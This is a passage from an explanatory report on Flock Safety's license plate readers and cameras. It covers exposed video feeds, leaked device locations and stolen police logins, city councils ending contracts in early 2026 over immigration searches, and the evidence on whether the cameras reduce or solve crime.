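Other parts of Flock's statement are harder to accept. The company said the only visible content was video "comparable to what can be observed from a public roadway." Footage of a playground or a bike path does not fit that description well, and a person on the street cannot replay a month of other people's movements. Flock also said nobody had accessed sensitive information, although Jordan had used the footage to identify people.

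Accounts differ on how much control outsiders had. Flock said the interface did not allow "camera control". 404 Media reported that anyone could change settings, while PetaPixel's *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025) said administrative controls worked in some cases. Flock and the news outlets could both be right if outsiders could change settings but not steer the camera. WPTV also reported that outsiders could delete video, which would matter to police who needed it as evidence. Flock's public statement did not mention deletion.

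Flock called the problem "isolated" and said press coverage had exaggerated it. Sixty cameras would be less than 0.1 percent of the 80,000 that Flock claimed in 2025. But most of those may be plate readers, and Flock did not say how many Condors it had. In an email to a Virginia police chief that month, Langley wrote that Flock and the police were "under coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness".

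### Flaws in the plate readers

Researchers had been reporting problems with Flock's other devices since early 2025. *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, from Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of the company, says that flaws reported in February were still unpatched in November. Part of its evidence is that Flock had not confirmed any fixes to the researcher, but Flock could have made fixes without confirming them.

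Flock said that an attacker would need physical access to a device to exploit the flaws. In November 2025, Jordan and others discussed the flaws in a video. Flock dismissed it as misleading and objected to a claim that the group had "hacked 80,000 Flock cameras". The objection is reasonable if an attacker has to open each camera by hand, because a flaw shared by 80,000 cameras doesn't mean that all of them were hacked.

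However, getting physical access to a camera on a roadside pole is not very difficult. In September 2026, hackers published software from a plate reader they had stolen. They had extracted 1.6 million images from it, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*. The expert in the article said the hackers had not breached Flock's cloud network. Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, examined the published files and found login details written into the software.

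Flock also paid the security firm Bishop Fox to test its products between January and March 2026. *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026) reports that the testers, who had access to Flock's source code, found two flaws rated critical and seven rated high. Flock published a summary that September and said none of the flaws had led to outside access to customer data. Only customers can read the full report. Van Pelt, a critic of Flock who created HaveIBeenFlocked, points out that most of the flaws probably existed before the testing began.

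### Stolen passwords and the letter to the Federal Trade Commission

A stolen password could give an outsider far more than one camera's images. On November 3, 2025, seven weeks before the Condor report, Wyden and Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Flock for negligent security. Their main complaint was that Flock did not require police to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. Flock had confirmed to Congress in October that this was optional.

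Without that second check, anyone who learned an officer's password could log in and search whatever the officer could search. For departments in National Lookup, that included cameras across the country. Departments that had turned on the second check could still use codes sent by text message, which attackers can intercept or trick people into revealing. Federal agencies must use methods designed to resist such tricks, but Flock had no built-in support for them.

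Congressional staff found passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts in a public database of logins stolen by malware. Jordan also gave them a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum where someone appeared to be selling Flock accounts. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* reported that a different database contained 85 Flock logins, some from police and sheriffs' offices. The two counts may overlap. It was unclear whether the 85 logins still worked, but hackers had collected some of them as recently as October.

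The letter from Senator Ron Wyden's office does not identify any search that a hacker made with a stolen password. Its best evidence of actual misuse is that a DEA agent used a Palos Heights detective's account. The detective confirmed that members of his DEA task force commonly used his login. His department did not turn on multi-factor authentication until a 404 Media reporter discovered the sharing.

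Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argued that a mandatory second login check would have made the detective approve every login from a new computer. He could still have shared his account willingly, but he would have known when someone else was logging in, and a thief with only his password would have found it much harder to get in.

The lawmakers argued that Flock's policy was probably an unfair business practice under federal law. They cited four cases in which the FTC had made the same argument, against Uber, Chegg, Drizly and Blackbaud. Their letter says the commission "held" that the companies had acted unfairly, but *Wyden, Krishnamoorthi Urge FTC to Investigate Surveillance Tech Company*, the press release from Wyden's office, describes the cases as settlements. The settlements show that the FTC has been willing to act on this issue, but they are weaker precedents than court rulings.

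The FTC does not appear to have responded publicly to the letter. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so it could have opened one without announcing it. In August 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded documents from Flock for his own investigation, according to Solender (2026), in *Scoop*.

### The camera locations taken in 2025

In November 2025, shortly before the Condor report, cybersecurity researcher Joshua Michael found another security problem. A public Flock website that did not require a login contained an access key, which opened a mapping service that held the locations of Flock's devices. The problem became widely known only in September 2026.

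Michael reported the key to Flock on November 13. He sent two more messages before the company replied that it was looking into it. In December he downloaded the location data. He published a technical account in January 2026 and a map of the devices on September 23.

The map shows more than 170,000 cameras and 130,000 other devices, including 27,000 acoustic detectors. Mazurov (2026), in *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline*, checked six locations in Arizona and found a Flock camera at each. Flock claimed only about 120,000 cameras at the time. Carscoops' *Researcher Maps 300,000 Flock Devices, Then Flock Tries To Take It Down* (2026) notes that Flock's figure covers plate readers, so different definitions of a camera may explain part of the gap.

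The leak revealed where police had put their cameras. The database also listed devices in detention centers and one labeled "FBI Pilot Camera" at the bureau's headquarters. Flock told customers in a notice that the leak did not expose images or records of drivers' movements.

Flock told customers that it had fixed the vulnerability in December 2025 and had seen no sign at the time that anyone had taken data. Bot Mutiny's *Flock Surveillance Map Shows About 300,000 Devices* (2026), which summarizes Mazurov's reporting, says Flock appears to have fixed it only after Michael's January post. Either way, the key still worked for some time after Michael first reported it.

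In January 2026, Flock published a blog post saying that it "has never been hacked" and that "there has not been a leak of Flock information." Michael had the location data by then. He argues that Flock either knew about the download and hid it or failed to notice it. The company's notice to customers suggests the latter.

The blog post also claimed, more narrowly, that Flock's cloud platform had never had a data breach. That could still be true, because the location data came from an outside mapping service and the Condor video came from an interface on the cameras. The broader claim was wrong, and Flock had acknowledged the open Condor feeds only weeks before.

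Flock now accuses Michael of taking the data unlawfully and says it has notified law enforcement. A company working for Flock also filed a trademark complaint to try to get his map taken down, similar to Flock's objection to DeFlock's name in 2025.

Records of police searches have also leaked. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* reported that the two search engines showed officers' reasons for searches and sometimes the plates they had looked up. Flock confirmed the leak. Police departments had separately released unredacted logs in late 2025, which Flock blamed on an increase in public records requests, according to 404 Media.

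### Why councils worried about security

The Condor exposure was a separate failure from the immigration searches, which went through Flock accounts. The Condor feeds required no account, and no source connects them to ICE, the Border Patrol or any other immigration agency. Leaving National Lookup to keep out immigration agencies would not have protected a city's Condors, and Flock's repair of the Condors did not limit immigration searches.

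Weak logins affected both problems. A city could refuse to share data with federal agencies and still have a federal agent searching under a local officer's name, as in Palos Heights.

The common problem for councils was that they could not promise residents who would see their data. Sharing settings apply only to people who log in, and they work as intended only if the person logging in is the account's owner. The network audit records searches of plate data, so a city could not use it to find out who had watched an open video feed.

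Cities also had to rely on Flock for most of their information about these failures. Cedar Rapids police told residents that Flock had assured the department that "safeguards are in place to prevent further unauthorized access". Police in Vero Beach, Florida, said the exposure had not affected them, but did not answer WPTV's questions about how they checked Flock's security. Flock had already given customers false assurances about its work with DHS, so councils had reason to doubt its assurances about security too. Some cited security when they voted on their contracts in early 2026.

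## The council votes of January to March 2026

On January 7, 2026, an ICE agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis. She was one of two American citizens whom federal agents shot dead in the city that month, during the Trump administration's immigration crackdowns across the country (Mountain View Voice, *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data*, 2026). Neither death had any known connection to Flock's cameras, but they affected how some local officials thought about license plate data. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, told NPR that Good's killing was a turning point that convinced her the city "should in no way consciously be in this system at all" (Michigan Public, *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers*, 2026).

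The Institute for Justice lists at least 16 local governments that ended a contract or let one lapse between January and March. Most had faced months of complaints before Good was killed. Bend, Oregon, dropped its cameras on the day of the killing, after residents had campaigned for weeks.

### Santa Cruz

Santa Cruz had eight Flock cameras. Police Chief Bernie Escalante told the council on November 18, 2025, that his department had inadvertently and illegally shared plate data with police in other states, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Out-of-state law enforcement accessed Santa Cruz Police license plate camera data* (2025). He said the sharing ended on February 11, 2025, when Flock disabled it in California.

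Police inside California could still search the city's cameras. Santa Cruz Local's *Dozens of California agencies shared license plate data with feds* (2025) analyzed logs from June 2024 to October 2025 and found that 32 agencies ran nearly 4,000 searches with immigration-related terms in the reason field. Get The Flock Out, a local campaign group, counted more than 3,700 such searches up to August 2025. Officers entered "HSI" for more than 2,700 of those and "ICE" for nearly 900, according to Lookout Santa Cruz.

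Escalante said it was hard to tell how many of these searches concerned immigration, because Homeland Security also investigates other matters. His point applies to the HSI searches, which made up almost three-quarters of the campaigners' total. The "ICE" entries are stronger evidence of immigration enforcement, although some officers may have written "ICE" when they meant HSI.

Few searches listed an immigration-related reason after July 2025, by which time news reports had exposed the practice. But many of the same agencies later ran hundreds of searches with no case number and no reason beyond "investigation". They may have stopped helping federal agents or only stopped recording that they did.

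The city first tried to keep the cameras under tighter rules. In November its police withdrew from statewide sharing and began approving other agencies case by case, an approach Escalante had called overly burdensome three weeks earlier. The city also planned to require written promises from those agencies and amend its contract with Flock.

In early January, O'Hara and two colleagues, Shebreh Kalantari-Johnson and Renee Golder, cut that process short and recommended leaving Flock. They wrote that the risk "cannot be adequately mitigated under the current vendor relationship and federal administration", Lookout Santa Cruz reported. Kalantari-Johnson had voted for the original contract. O'Hara was not reassured by Flock's new menu of search reasons, because an officer could pick a more "palatable" one.

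The council voted on January 13 after more than an hour of public comment. Sergeant Joshua Trog, president of the police officers' association, was the only speaker who wanted to keep Flock. He said residents' privacy concerns were valid but that officers would lose an effective tool. Escalante said the cameras had helped his department make 26 arrests between June 2024 and September 2025, according to Santa Cruz Local (2026).

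O'Hara told the meeting that the city could not guarantee how others would use its data, even if it trusted its own officers. Councilmember Sonja Brunner proposed keeping the cameras but sharing data only with police in the county and in adjoining counties that promised not to search it on behalf of federal agencies. Independent audits would check whether they kept the promise. Nobody seconded the motion, and the council then voted 6–1 to end the contract, with Brunner against.

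The decision also directed staff to explore other plate-reader suppliers with stronger local controls and privacy safeguards. Golder hoped they would find one, but Mayor Fred Keeley, who had opposed the first contract, doubted that any company could meet those conditions. Peter Gelblum of the ACLU's local chapter opposed any replacement, arguing that the city could rule out misuse only by collecting no data, Santa Cruz Local reported.

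The contract was due to expire on March 27, so the vote ended it only about six weeks early, on February 12. Police stopped using the system within days, Lookout Santa Cruz reported.

Nearby Capitola and Watsonville kept their cameras. Capitola had 10 and Watsonville 37, according to City on Hill Press' *Santa Cruz Voted to End Its Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). Capitola's logs included more than three million searches by federal and out-of-state agencies in 2024 and early 2025. Police and sheriffs ran at least 190 of them for ICE. A Georgia police chief also searched Capitola's data and was later arrested on charges of using plate readers to stalk people.

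### Other decisions in January

Santa Cruz was the first California city to leave Flock. Los Altos Hills followed two days later, according to a town notice quoted in a reader comment on the Mountain View Voice article. The table shows the January decisions listed by the Institute for Justice.

| Place | Date in January | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend, Oregon | 7 | City manager declined to renew; council agreed and had the cameras switched off | Residents' concerns about privacy and security |
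| Santa Cruz, California | 13 | Council voted 6–1 to end the contract | Data sharing, distrust of Flock and fear of immigration enforcement |
| Los Altos Hills, California | 15 | Council voted to end the contract | Privacy |
| Sunset Valley, Texas | Day not listed | Council voted 4–1 against renewal | None listed |
| Natick, Massachusetts | Day not listed | Town voted against renewal after a pilot | None listed |
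| Watertown, Massachusetts | Day not listed | City canceled before installation | None listed |
| Greenfield, Massachusetts | Day not listed | Town ended the program | Lack of money |

Greenfield's reason was financial, and the list gives no reason for three of the other places, so not all seven should be counted as protests against immigration searches.

Bend had four cameras. KTVZ reported that the city manager had authority over the contract because it cost less than $250,000. OPB's *Bend is the latest Oregon city to turn off Flock cameras* (2026) reported that residents had been criticizing the cameras on Reddit, where users also shared a YouTuber's December 22 video about how easily people could collect Flock data. The Source's *Bend Will Not Renew Flock Camera Contract in May* reported that a police captain told the council the cameras had helped uncover a multistate theft scheme and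 recover at least $35,000 in stolen property.

Other places restricted data sharing instead. Columbia Heights, a suburb of Minneapolis, stopped sharing data outside Minnesota in January and restricted access within the state in February. Northeaster's *Heights cancels contract with Flock* reports that ICE's possible access to the data was a primary concern among residents.

### Mountain View discovers two open settings

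Police in the Silicon Valley city of Mountain View thought that other agencies could search their camera data only with the department's approval, which about 75 California agencies had. On January 30, the city disclosed that many agencies without approval had also been searching the data.

One of the two problems Mountain View found was a nationwide search setting that had been on from August to November 2024, when the city had only one camera. The federal users who searched the city's data included two ATF offices, two Air Force bases, the General Services Administration's inspector general and a national recreation area in Nevada, according to the city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). KTVU's *Mountain View turns off license plate readers because of 'unauthorized' federal use* reports that ICE was not on the list.

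The statewide setting had been on for much longer, covering 29 of the city's 30 cameras until police disabled it on January 5, 2026. The last camera was installed after that. The Mountain View Voice found that more than 250 unapproved California agencies had run roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025.

That is about 1,500 searches a day, but most were probably routine statewide searches that happened to include Mountain View's cameras. The police blacked out the reason field before releasing the logs, so it is unknown how many searches concerned immigration. Police Chief Mike Canfield said that nothing had "jumped off the page" in an initial review.

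The agencies Mountain View had approved included the El Cajon police. California is suing El Cajon for sharing plate data outside the state. The El Cajon police had run about 7,000 searches that included Mountain View's cameras, and Mountain View revoked their access after the Voice asked about the arrangement. According to Get The Flock Out's data, Mountain View's police were also among the departments that had searched Santa Cruz's cameras with immigration-related terms.

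Canfield blamed Flock, saying the company had never told the police they could configure either setting, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). The city said Flock had turned on the nationwide setting without the department's permission or knowledge. Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority" over sharing. If the city is right, Mountain View did not have sole authority. A record of who changed the settings would help resolve the dispute.

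The police also missed chances to find the problem. Canfield said the department's regular audits had looked mainly at searches by its own officers. The city credited the discovery to an audit that the department had initiated, but Canfield told the Voice that a public records request the newspaper filed the previous July had partly prompted the audit.

Canfield switched off all the cameras on February 2. Palo Alto Daily Post's *Police chief turns off Flock cameras after feds tap city data* (2026) reported that he still thought the cameras helped solve crimes, but wrote, "I personally no longer have confidence in this particular vendor." On February 24, the council unanimously accepted his recommendation to end the contract.

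Dozens of residents had spoken against Flock at the meeting. San José Spotlight (2026) reported that George Duque, who had fled Colombia with his family 35 years earlier, said he could not imagine how he would have felt as a newcomer knowing that ICE was looking for people like them. Councilmember Chris Clark raised the idea of letting police keep searching other cities' Flock data after their own cameras were gone. His colleagues rejected this, and one warned that it could complicate the city's attempt to recover some of the $154,650 it had paid Flock.

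Santa Clara County, which includes Mountain View, also excluded Flock that month under a new surveillance policy, according to KQED's *Santa Clara County Leaders Cut Out Flock Safety in New Surveillance Policy*.

### Denver replaces Flock with Axon

Denver's dispute lasted almost a year and ended with a new supplier. The city installed 111 Flock cameras in 2024 and let police departments nationwide search their data. Between June 2024 and April 2025, police ran more than 1,400 immigration-related searches that included Denver's data, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Frequent immigration-related searches of Denver Flock camera data revealed in logs*, a summary of Colorado Newsline's reporting. Denver police withdrew from the national network on April 8, 2025, after council members objected, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

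In May 2025, the council voted 12–0 against a two-year, $666,000 extension of the contract. Mayor Mike Johnston's office had first supported the extension but then asked the council to reject it, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025). Johnston planned to keep the cameras running while a task force studied them.

That July, his administration signed a new $498,500 contract without a council vote, according to Axios' *Denver license plate readers raise mass surveillance concerns* (2025). Contracts need the council's approval starting at $500,000. In October, Johnston extended the arrangement for another five months at no cost, again avoiding a vote. Councilwoman Flor Alvidrez said she was tired of "major public safety decisions made behind council's back", according to Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City’s Use of Flock License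 Plate Readers*.

The October extension required Flock to pay $100,000 each time it shared Denver's data with a federal agency. Outside police departments that wanted access had to promise not to share information with federal agencies for immigration enforcement. Councilman Kevin Flynn was satisfied with these terms, but others still distrusted the company. The mayor's office said there were no examples of ICE using data from Denver's cameras for deportations. Flock's logs do not record results, so they could not be used to confirm or disprove this.

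Johnston dropped Flock as Denver's plate reader vendor on February 24, 2026, the day of Mountain View's vote. A few days earlier, City Auditor Tim O'Brien had refused to countersign the contract because of "a risk of liability for the city", according to Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026). Johnston said the city had heard the community "loud and clear" and would buy plate readers from Axon, which already supplied the city's body cameras. Flock said it hoped to work with Denver again.

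The $150,000 Axon contract covered 50 cameras for one year. It required Axon to delete data after 21 days unless police needed it for an active investigation, and barred the company from using the data to train AI. Johnston said that only Denver police would have access, but Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026) reported that other Colorado police could have access if they accepted Denver's standards.

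The council approved the contract 7–6 on March 31, the day Flock's cameras came down. Some objections were about timing. According to the ACLU, the council received the contract only five days before a committee voted on it, and the city's surveillance task force received it the day after that vote. Councilwoman Sarah Parady wanted a surveillance ordinance first, so that the police and the mayor could not expand the system on their own. According to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026), Flynn thought the contract's protections were stronger than an ordinance's would be.

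Councilwoman Shontel Lewis objected to Axon itself because it also works with DHS. Johnston promised that no federal agent could access the data "now or ever". But according to the city's description of the contract, outside requests go to the city attorney, who can challenge them in court, so a judge could presumably still order the city to hand over data.

The city council in Syracuse, New York, revoked the city's Flock contract in March, according to Kris Tonski's list of local measures on immigration. Central Current's *Syracuse lawmakers ice out Flock Safety* reported that the replacement supplier had contracts with ICE.

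### Lynnwood, South Tucson and Ithaca

The city council of Lynnwood, Washington, voted 7–0 on February 23 to end its Flock contract, having already switched off the city's 25 cameras in October. The cameras had gone live in June 2025 with the nationwide setting on, and Police Chief Cole Langdon turned it off nine days later. In that time, out-of-state agencies searched the city's data more than 100,000 times, according to The Daily Herald's *Lynnwood becomes one of the 1st in the state to terminate Flock* (2026).

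At least 16 of those 100,000 searches, from two agencies, were directly related to immigration enforcement. But all of them broke Lynnwood's rules, because the city had meant to allow only Washington agencies that had signed an agreement. When the police asked Flock about the searches, its representatives "were not sure how this was happening", Langdon said. This makes it more believable that other departments had not understood their settings either.

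Mayor George Hurst asked the council to wait three weeks, until the state legislative session ended. A bill to regulate plate readers was pending, and Langdon said he would be comfortable turning the cameras back on if it passed. He also said other suppliers charged more, which mattered in a city with a $5 million deficit. Councilmember Isabel Mata replied that "public trust cannot be put on hold" while the city waited to see whether new safeguards worked.

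In the same month, South Tucson, Arizona, voted 5–1 to end its contract immediately, halfway through a two-year term. The city covers a square mile and had five plate readers and five video cameras, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The newspaper connected the vote to reports that police across the country had used Flock data for immigration-related searches.

Albany, Oregon, voted in February to switch off its only installed Flock camera, one of four planned. Someone then stole the camera, according to *Albany City Council will decide whether to turn the city's Flock camera back on* (Moore, 2026).

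Ithaca, New York, voted unanimously on March 4 to remove its 22 cameras and end the contract as soon as legally possible. Alderperson Robin Trumble, who introduced the resolution, cited privacy and possible misuse of the data. The vote followed months of pressure over those issues and the city's sanctuary protections, according to WSYR's *Flock Safety Set to Exit Ithaca After Council Vote* (2026).

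Ithaca's debate was mainly about how the cameras could be used in the future. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Common Council Votes to End Ithaca’s Contract With Flock Safety* (2026) reported fears that they could help ICE, or help other states track people who came to the area for abortions. At Cornell University, which has its own Flock cameras, students and faculty worried about surveillance of visa holders and political activity. The newspaper's report on the vote does not mention any immigration search of Ithaca's own data. Residents also urged the council not to hire another surveillance company.

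### The case for staying

The council in Florence, a small town on the Oregon coast, voted 3–2 on February 2 to keep the town's six cameras, with the mayor casting the deciding vote. Residents had spoken against the cameras at that meeting and at a forum in January. Only four of more than 35 written comments supported Flock, Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported.

Police Chief John Pitcher told the council that only Oregon police agencies had access to the data. As in Yakima, this restriction kept out federal accounts and police in other states, but it didn't prevent local officers from running searches on behalf of federal agents. Santa Cruz had the same weakness after Flock closed the city's data to other states, and the thousands of searches in the city's logs came from California police.

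Supporters of the cameras also questioned whether the public meetings were representative. According to LAist, Councilmember Jon Primuth of South Pasadena, California, said he did not think Flock's opponents spoke for most residents. He also worried about changing suppliers when so many surrounding cities used Flock. People who attend council meetings are not a random sample of the city, so his first point is fair, but it does not show that most residents wanted the cameras.

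Police in nearly every city said the cameras helped them solve crimes, and many council members who voted to drop Flock agreed. In Santa Cruz and Mountain View, the main argument was over whether the city could control who searched its data, and officials there had lost confidence in Flock's assurances.

Some of the damage came from how Flock treated its critics. O'Hara said its leaders had too often dismissed real concerns and that Langley had responded poorly to criticism. In Staunton, Virginia, Police Chief Jim Williams had written to Langley to reject his claim that activists were attacking Flock and the police. Williams said the residents asking questions were engaged in "democracy in action". Staunton published the exchange a few days later, when it announced it was leaving Flock.

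Cities that distrusted Flock could switch to another supplier, as Denver did. But many residents objected to any company's plate readers, because every such database records the movements of people not suspected of a crime. Several Mountain View council members also said they had no interest in another plate reader program. A Flock spokesperson told Fortune that cities that left were "doing themselves a disservice" without solving the problems that worried them, according to *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026).

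### The Ring partnership ends

Flock also lost a planned partnership with Ring, Amazon's home camera company, in February. The companies had announced in October 2025 that they would connect Flock's software to Community Requests, a Ring feature that lets police ask residents for video. The connection would have made it easier for police who used Flock to get footage from private homes.

Ring then ran a Super Bowl advertisement on February 8 for a different feature, Search Party. The advertisement showed a user uploading a photo of a lost dog so that neighbors' cameras could look for it. Many viewers found this creepy and worried that the technology could be used to track people. Flock said it had not known about the advertisement and had no part in it.

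Ring canceled the partnership on February 12, according to a timeline in a City of Berkeley (2026) report. Both companies said it had turned out to need too much time and money, and Ring called the cancellation a joint decision. The backlash probably contributed, since the announcement came four days after the game, but neither company said so. The connection had never gone live, and Ring said no videos had passed between the services, so police lost no existing access.

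The public reaction to the advertisement does not explain all the cities' cancellations, although Gioino's article in Fortune presents it as their cause. Santa Cruz had voted and Mountain View had switched off its cameras before the Super Bowl. The advertisement may have hardened opposition in cities that voted later, but the main complaints in Lynnwood and Ithaca were about plate data.

### NPR's count

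By February 20, NPR had counted at least 30 localities that had canceled their contracts or deactivated their cameras since the start of 2025, many of them in the previous three months. Fortune later wrongly described all 30 as cancellations.

The true number was probably higher. The Institute for Justice's database, published that August, lists 28 cancellations from the start of 2025 to the end of January 2026 but excludes pauses. Redmond, Olympia and several other cities had paused their cameras by then, which would bring the total above 30 even without the February votes.

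The City of Berkeley's report lists Oak Park, Illinois, under both 2025 and 2026. It also gives 2025 as the year Denver canceled, although Denver's Flock contract ran until March 2026.

Thirty localities were still less than 1 percent of the more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies Flock served. The company told NPR that new police customers significantly outnumbered those leaving. Will Freeman, who runs the DeFlock map, expected more cities to drop Flock.

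## Whether the cameras help solve or prevent crime

Police in Columbus, Ohio, said in July 2026 that they would stop using Flock if the city asked, but that they would then solve "fewer crimes", according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). Police chiefs elsewhere have made the same argument to their councils. The cameras have clearly helped in some cases, but it is much harder to tell whether cities that use them solve a larger share of their crimes or have less crime.

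### What police use them for

Many crimes involve a car, and a witness may remember only its color and model. Officers can search stored sightings for that car once someone reports the crime. Hotlist alerts show them where a stolen car or a missing person's car is now.

Police in Richmond, California, credit their cameras with 274 arrests, 259 recovered cars and help in more than 900 criminal cases since March 2023, Richmondside (2026) reported. They also identified suspects' cars in 12 homicide cases, according to ABC7 News' *Residents rally to demand Richmond keep Flock cameras on and extend contract*. In Richmond, Virginia, the police chief cited a 2024 killing in which officers caught the suspects within 33 minutes (Axios' *Richmond police defend Flock cameras as backlash grows* (2026)). Flock's cameras got some of the credit when police found the body of the Brown University shooting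 suspect in December 2025, Michigan Public reported.

The City of San Francisco has described one case in more detail, from August 22, 2024, when its new Flock cameras alerted officers to a suspect's car. Police sent a drone, which filmed a car burglary in progress and then followed the car through the city, so officers did not have to chase it. They disabled the car, arrested three people and returned the stolen property.

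John Incontro, the police chief in San Marino, California, said plate data had also helped his officers rule out false leads, according to Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024).

A city could reasonably keep the cameras because they help solve a few murders or kidnappings a year, even if its overall crime figures never changed. But Flock has claimed that the cameras do much more than that.

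### Flock's national estimates

In February 2024, Flock announced that its technology helped solve 700,000 crimes a year, or 10 percent of all reported crime in the United States (Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024)). According to Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, the study behind this claim used data from 246 customers to identify factors associated with a higher rate of cases cleared with Flock's help, then applied the results to all of Flock's customers. This method cannot show how many of those crimes police would have solved without the cameras.

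The study's two listed authors were Flock employees, according to IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry. The paper credited Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University and Richard Helfers of the University of Texas at Tyler with "consultation". The trade site Police1 announced the study as a collaboration with independent criminologists (*Study validates impact of Flock Safety's LPR technology on crime clearance rates*).

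Nhan soon distanced himself from the study. "I personally would have done things much differently," he said in 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had changed his plans for further research on Flock because he found police departments' records "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistics. Forbes reported that six criminal justice academics also found the study's conclusions and Flock's marketing of them problematic. One of them, Jeffrey Fagan of Columbia University, doubted that the paper would pass peer review.

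Flock Safety now makes a different claim, estimating in *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) that its technology assisted in 20 percent of the cases that police solved in places with Flock. The figure comes from a survey in which 307 customer agencies estimated Flock's share of their solved cases. Flock used FBI data to give more weight to agencies that handle more crime. This stops small towns from distorting the average, but it does not make any department's estimate more accurate. Departments that liked Flock may also have been more willing to answer.

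Flock's new figure, a fifth of its customers' solved cases, is twice the old percentage but implies a smaller effect. Flock estimates that its customers handle a little over 40 percent of the country's crime. If they solve cases at about the same rate as other departments, a fifth of their solved cases would be roughly 8 percent of solved cases nationwide. Most reported crimes go unsolved, so that would be less than 5 percent of reported crime, compared with the 10 percent Flock claimed in 2024.

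Flock also estimated from the survey that it helps find 10,000 missing people each year. It projected this from the agencies that reported numbers, and its own tests gave a range of 8,000 to 19,600.

### San Marino's burglaries

Flock has also used individual cities in its marketing. San Marino, a small, wealthy city in Los Angeles County, installed its cameras in June 2020. From January to May 2021 it had seven residential burglaries, down from 32 in the same months of 2020. Flock promoted this drop of almost 80 percent and claimed that all crime in the city had fallen by 70 percent.

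Forbes looked at full years instead and found 60 residential burglaries in 2019 and 63 in 2023. Total serious crimes went from 230 to 231. Incontro, the police chief, agreed that the 70 percent claim was wrong and said, "I definitely need to talk to their marketing folks." A Flock spokesperson said the company was not promising other cities the same results, and that its case studies were meant to show how communities use the cameras to clear more cases.

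The full-year figures rule out a lasting 80 percent drop, but burglaries might have risen further without the cameras. In a city with about 60 burglaries a year, one active group of burglars could also change the total noticeably.

Forbes found a similar problem in Dayton, Ohio, where Flock claimed credit for a 43 percent fall in a neighborhood's crime between 2018 and 2020. The cameras arrived only in March 2020. Crime from March to July was 28 percent lower in 2020 than in 2019, but those were the first months of the pandemic.

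### Clearance rates in Atlanta

A clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by making an arrest. It can rise even when police solve no more crimes. In South Dakota, car thefts fell 27 percent in 2025 while arrests stayed almost level, so the clearance rate rose from 12 to 16 percent, according to KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*.

*Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (Atlanta Community Press Collective, 2026) uses FBI data to examine clearance rates in Atlanta, Flock's home city. The number of cameras that Atlanta police can view directly grew from 3,300 in November 2021 to 28,626 in July 2026, but most clearance rates hardly changed.

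| Crime in Atlanta | Clearance rate, 2021 | Clearance rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Robbery | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Burglary | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Theft from a vehicle | 1.4% | 2.8% |

These figures are weak evidence about Flock because the camera count covers a separate network, which runs on Axon software and includes privately owned cameras. Neither Flock nor the police will say how many plate readers the area has. There is also no comparison city, so Atlanta's rates might have been lower without the cameras.

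The homicide figure is also disputed. Atlanta's police chief put the 2025 clearance rate at 77.55 percent, and the department did not explain the difference when the Collective asked. If his figure is right, homicide clearances improved considerably.

### Independent studies

The two strongest experiments on plate readers are more than a decade old and tested cameras on patrol cars. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent camera-equipped patrols to places with many car thefts and found no detectable effect on theft. *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) reported a randomized experiment in which the readers led to more arrests and recovered cars but not fewer thefts. Both experiments provide little evidence about fixed cameras that monitor a road all day.

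*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined whether police in one large city closed more theft and robbery cases, and closed them sooner, after nearly 100 fixed readers went up. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* cites Koper and Lum's work as evidence that plate readers may raise clearance rates for car theft and robbery under certain conditions. The institute recruited 93 police agencies for its own larger evaluation. The project page lists a June 2024 end date but no publications.

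The best current evidence is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists at the University of South Carolina and former police officers. They describe it in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They used monthly FBI crime data to compare 216 police agencies that had installed fixed plate readers with about 1,800 others that served populations of similar size.

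Car thefts fell about 11 percent in the year after an agency's first camera went live, relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation. Police cleared about 16 percent more car thefts. If the clearance rate rose by the same proportion, an agency at the 2023 national average of 8.2 percent would have reached about 9.5 percent, leaving about nine in ten car thefts unsolved.

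Clearances began rising a few months before the cameras began operating. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, so the cameras cannot account for the whole increase. The same push might explain some of the fall in thefts.

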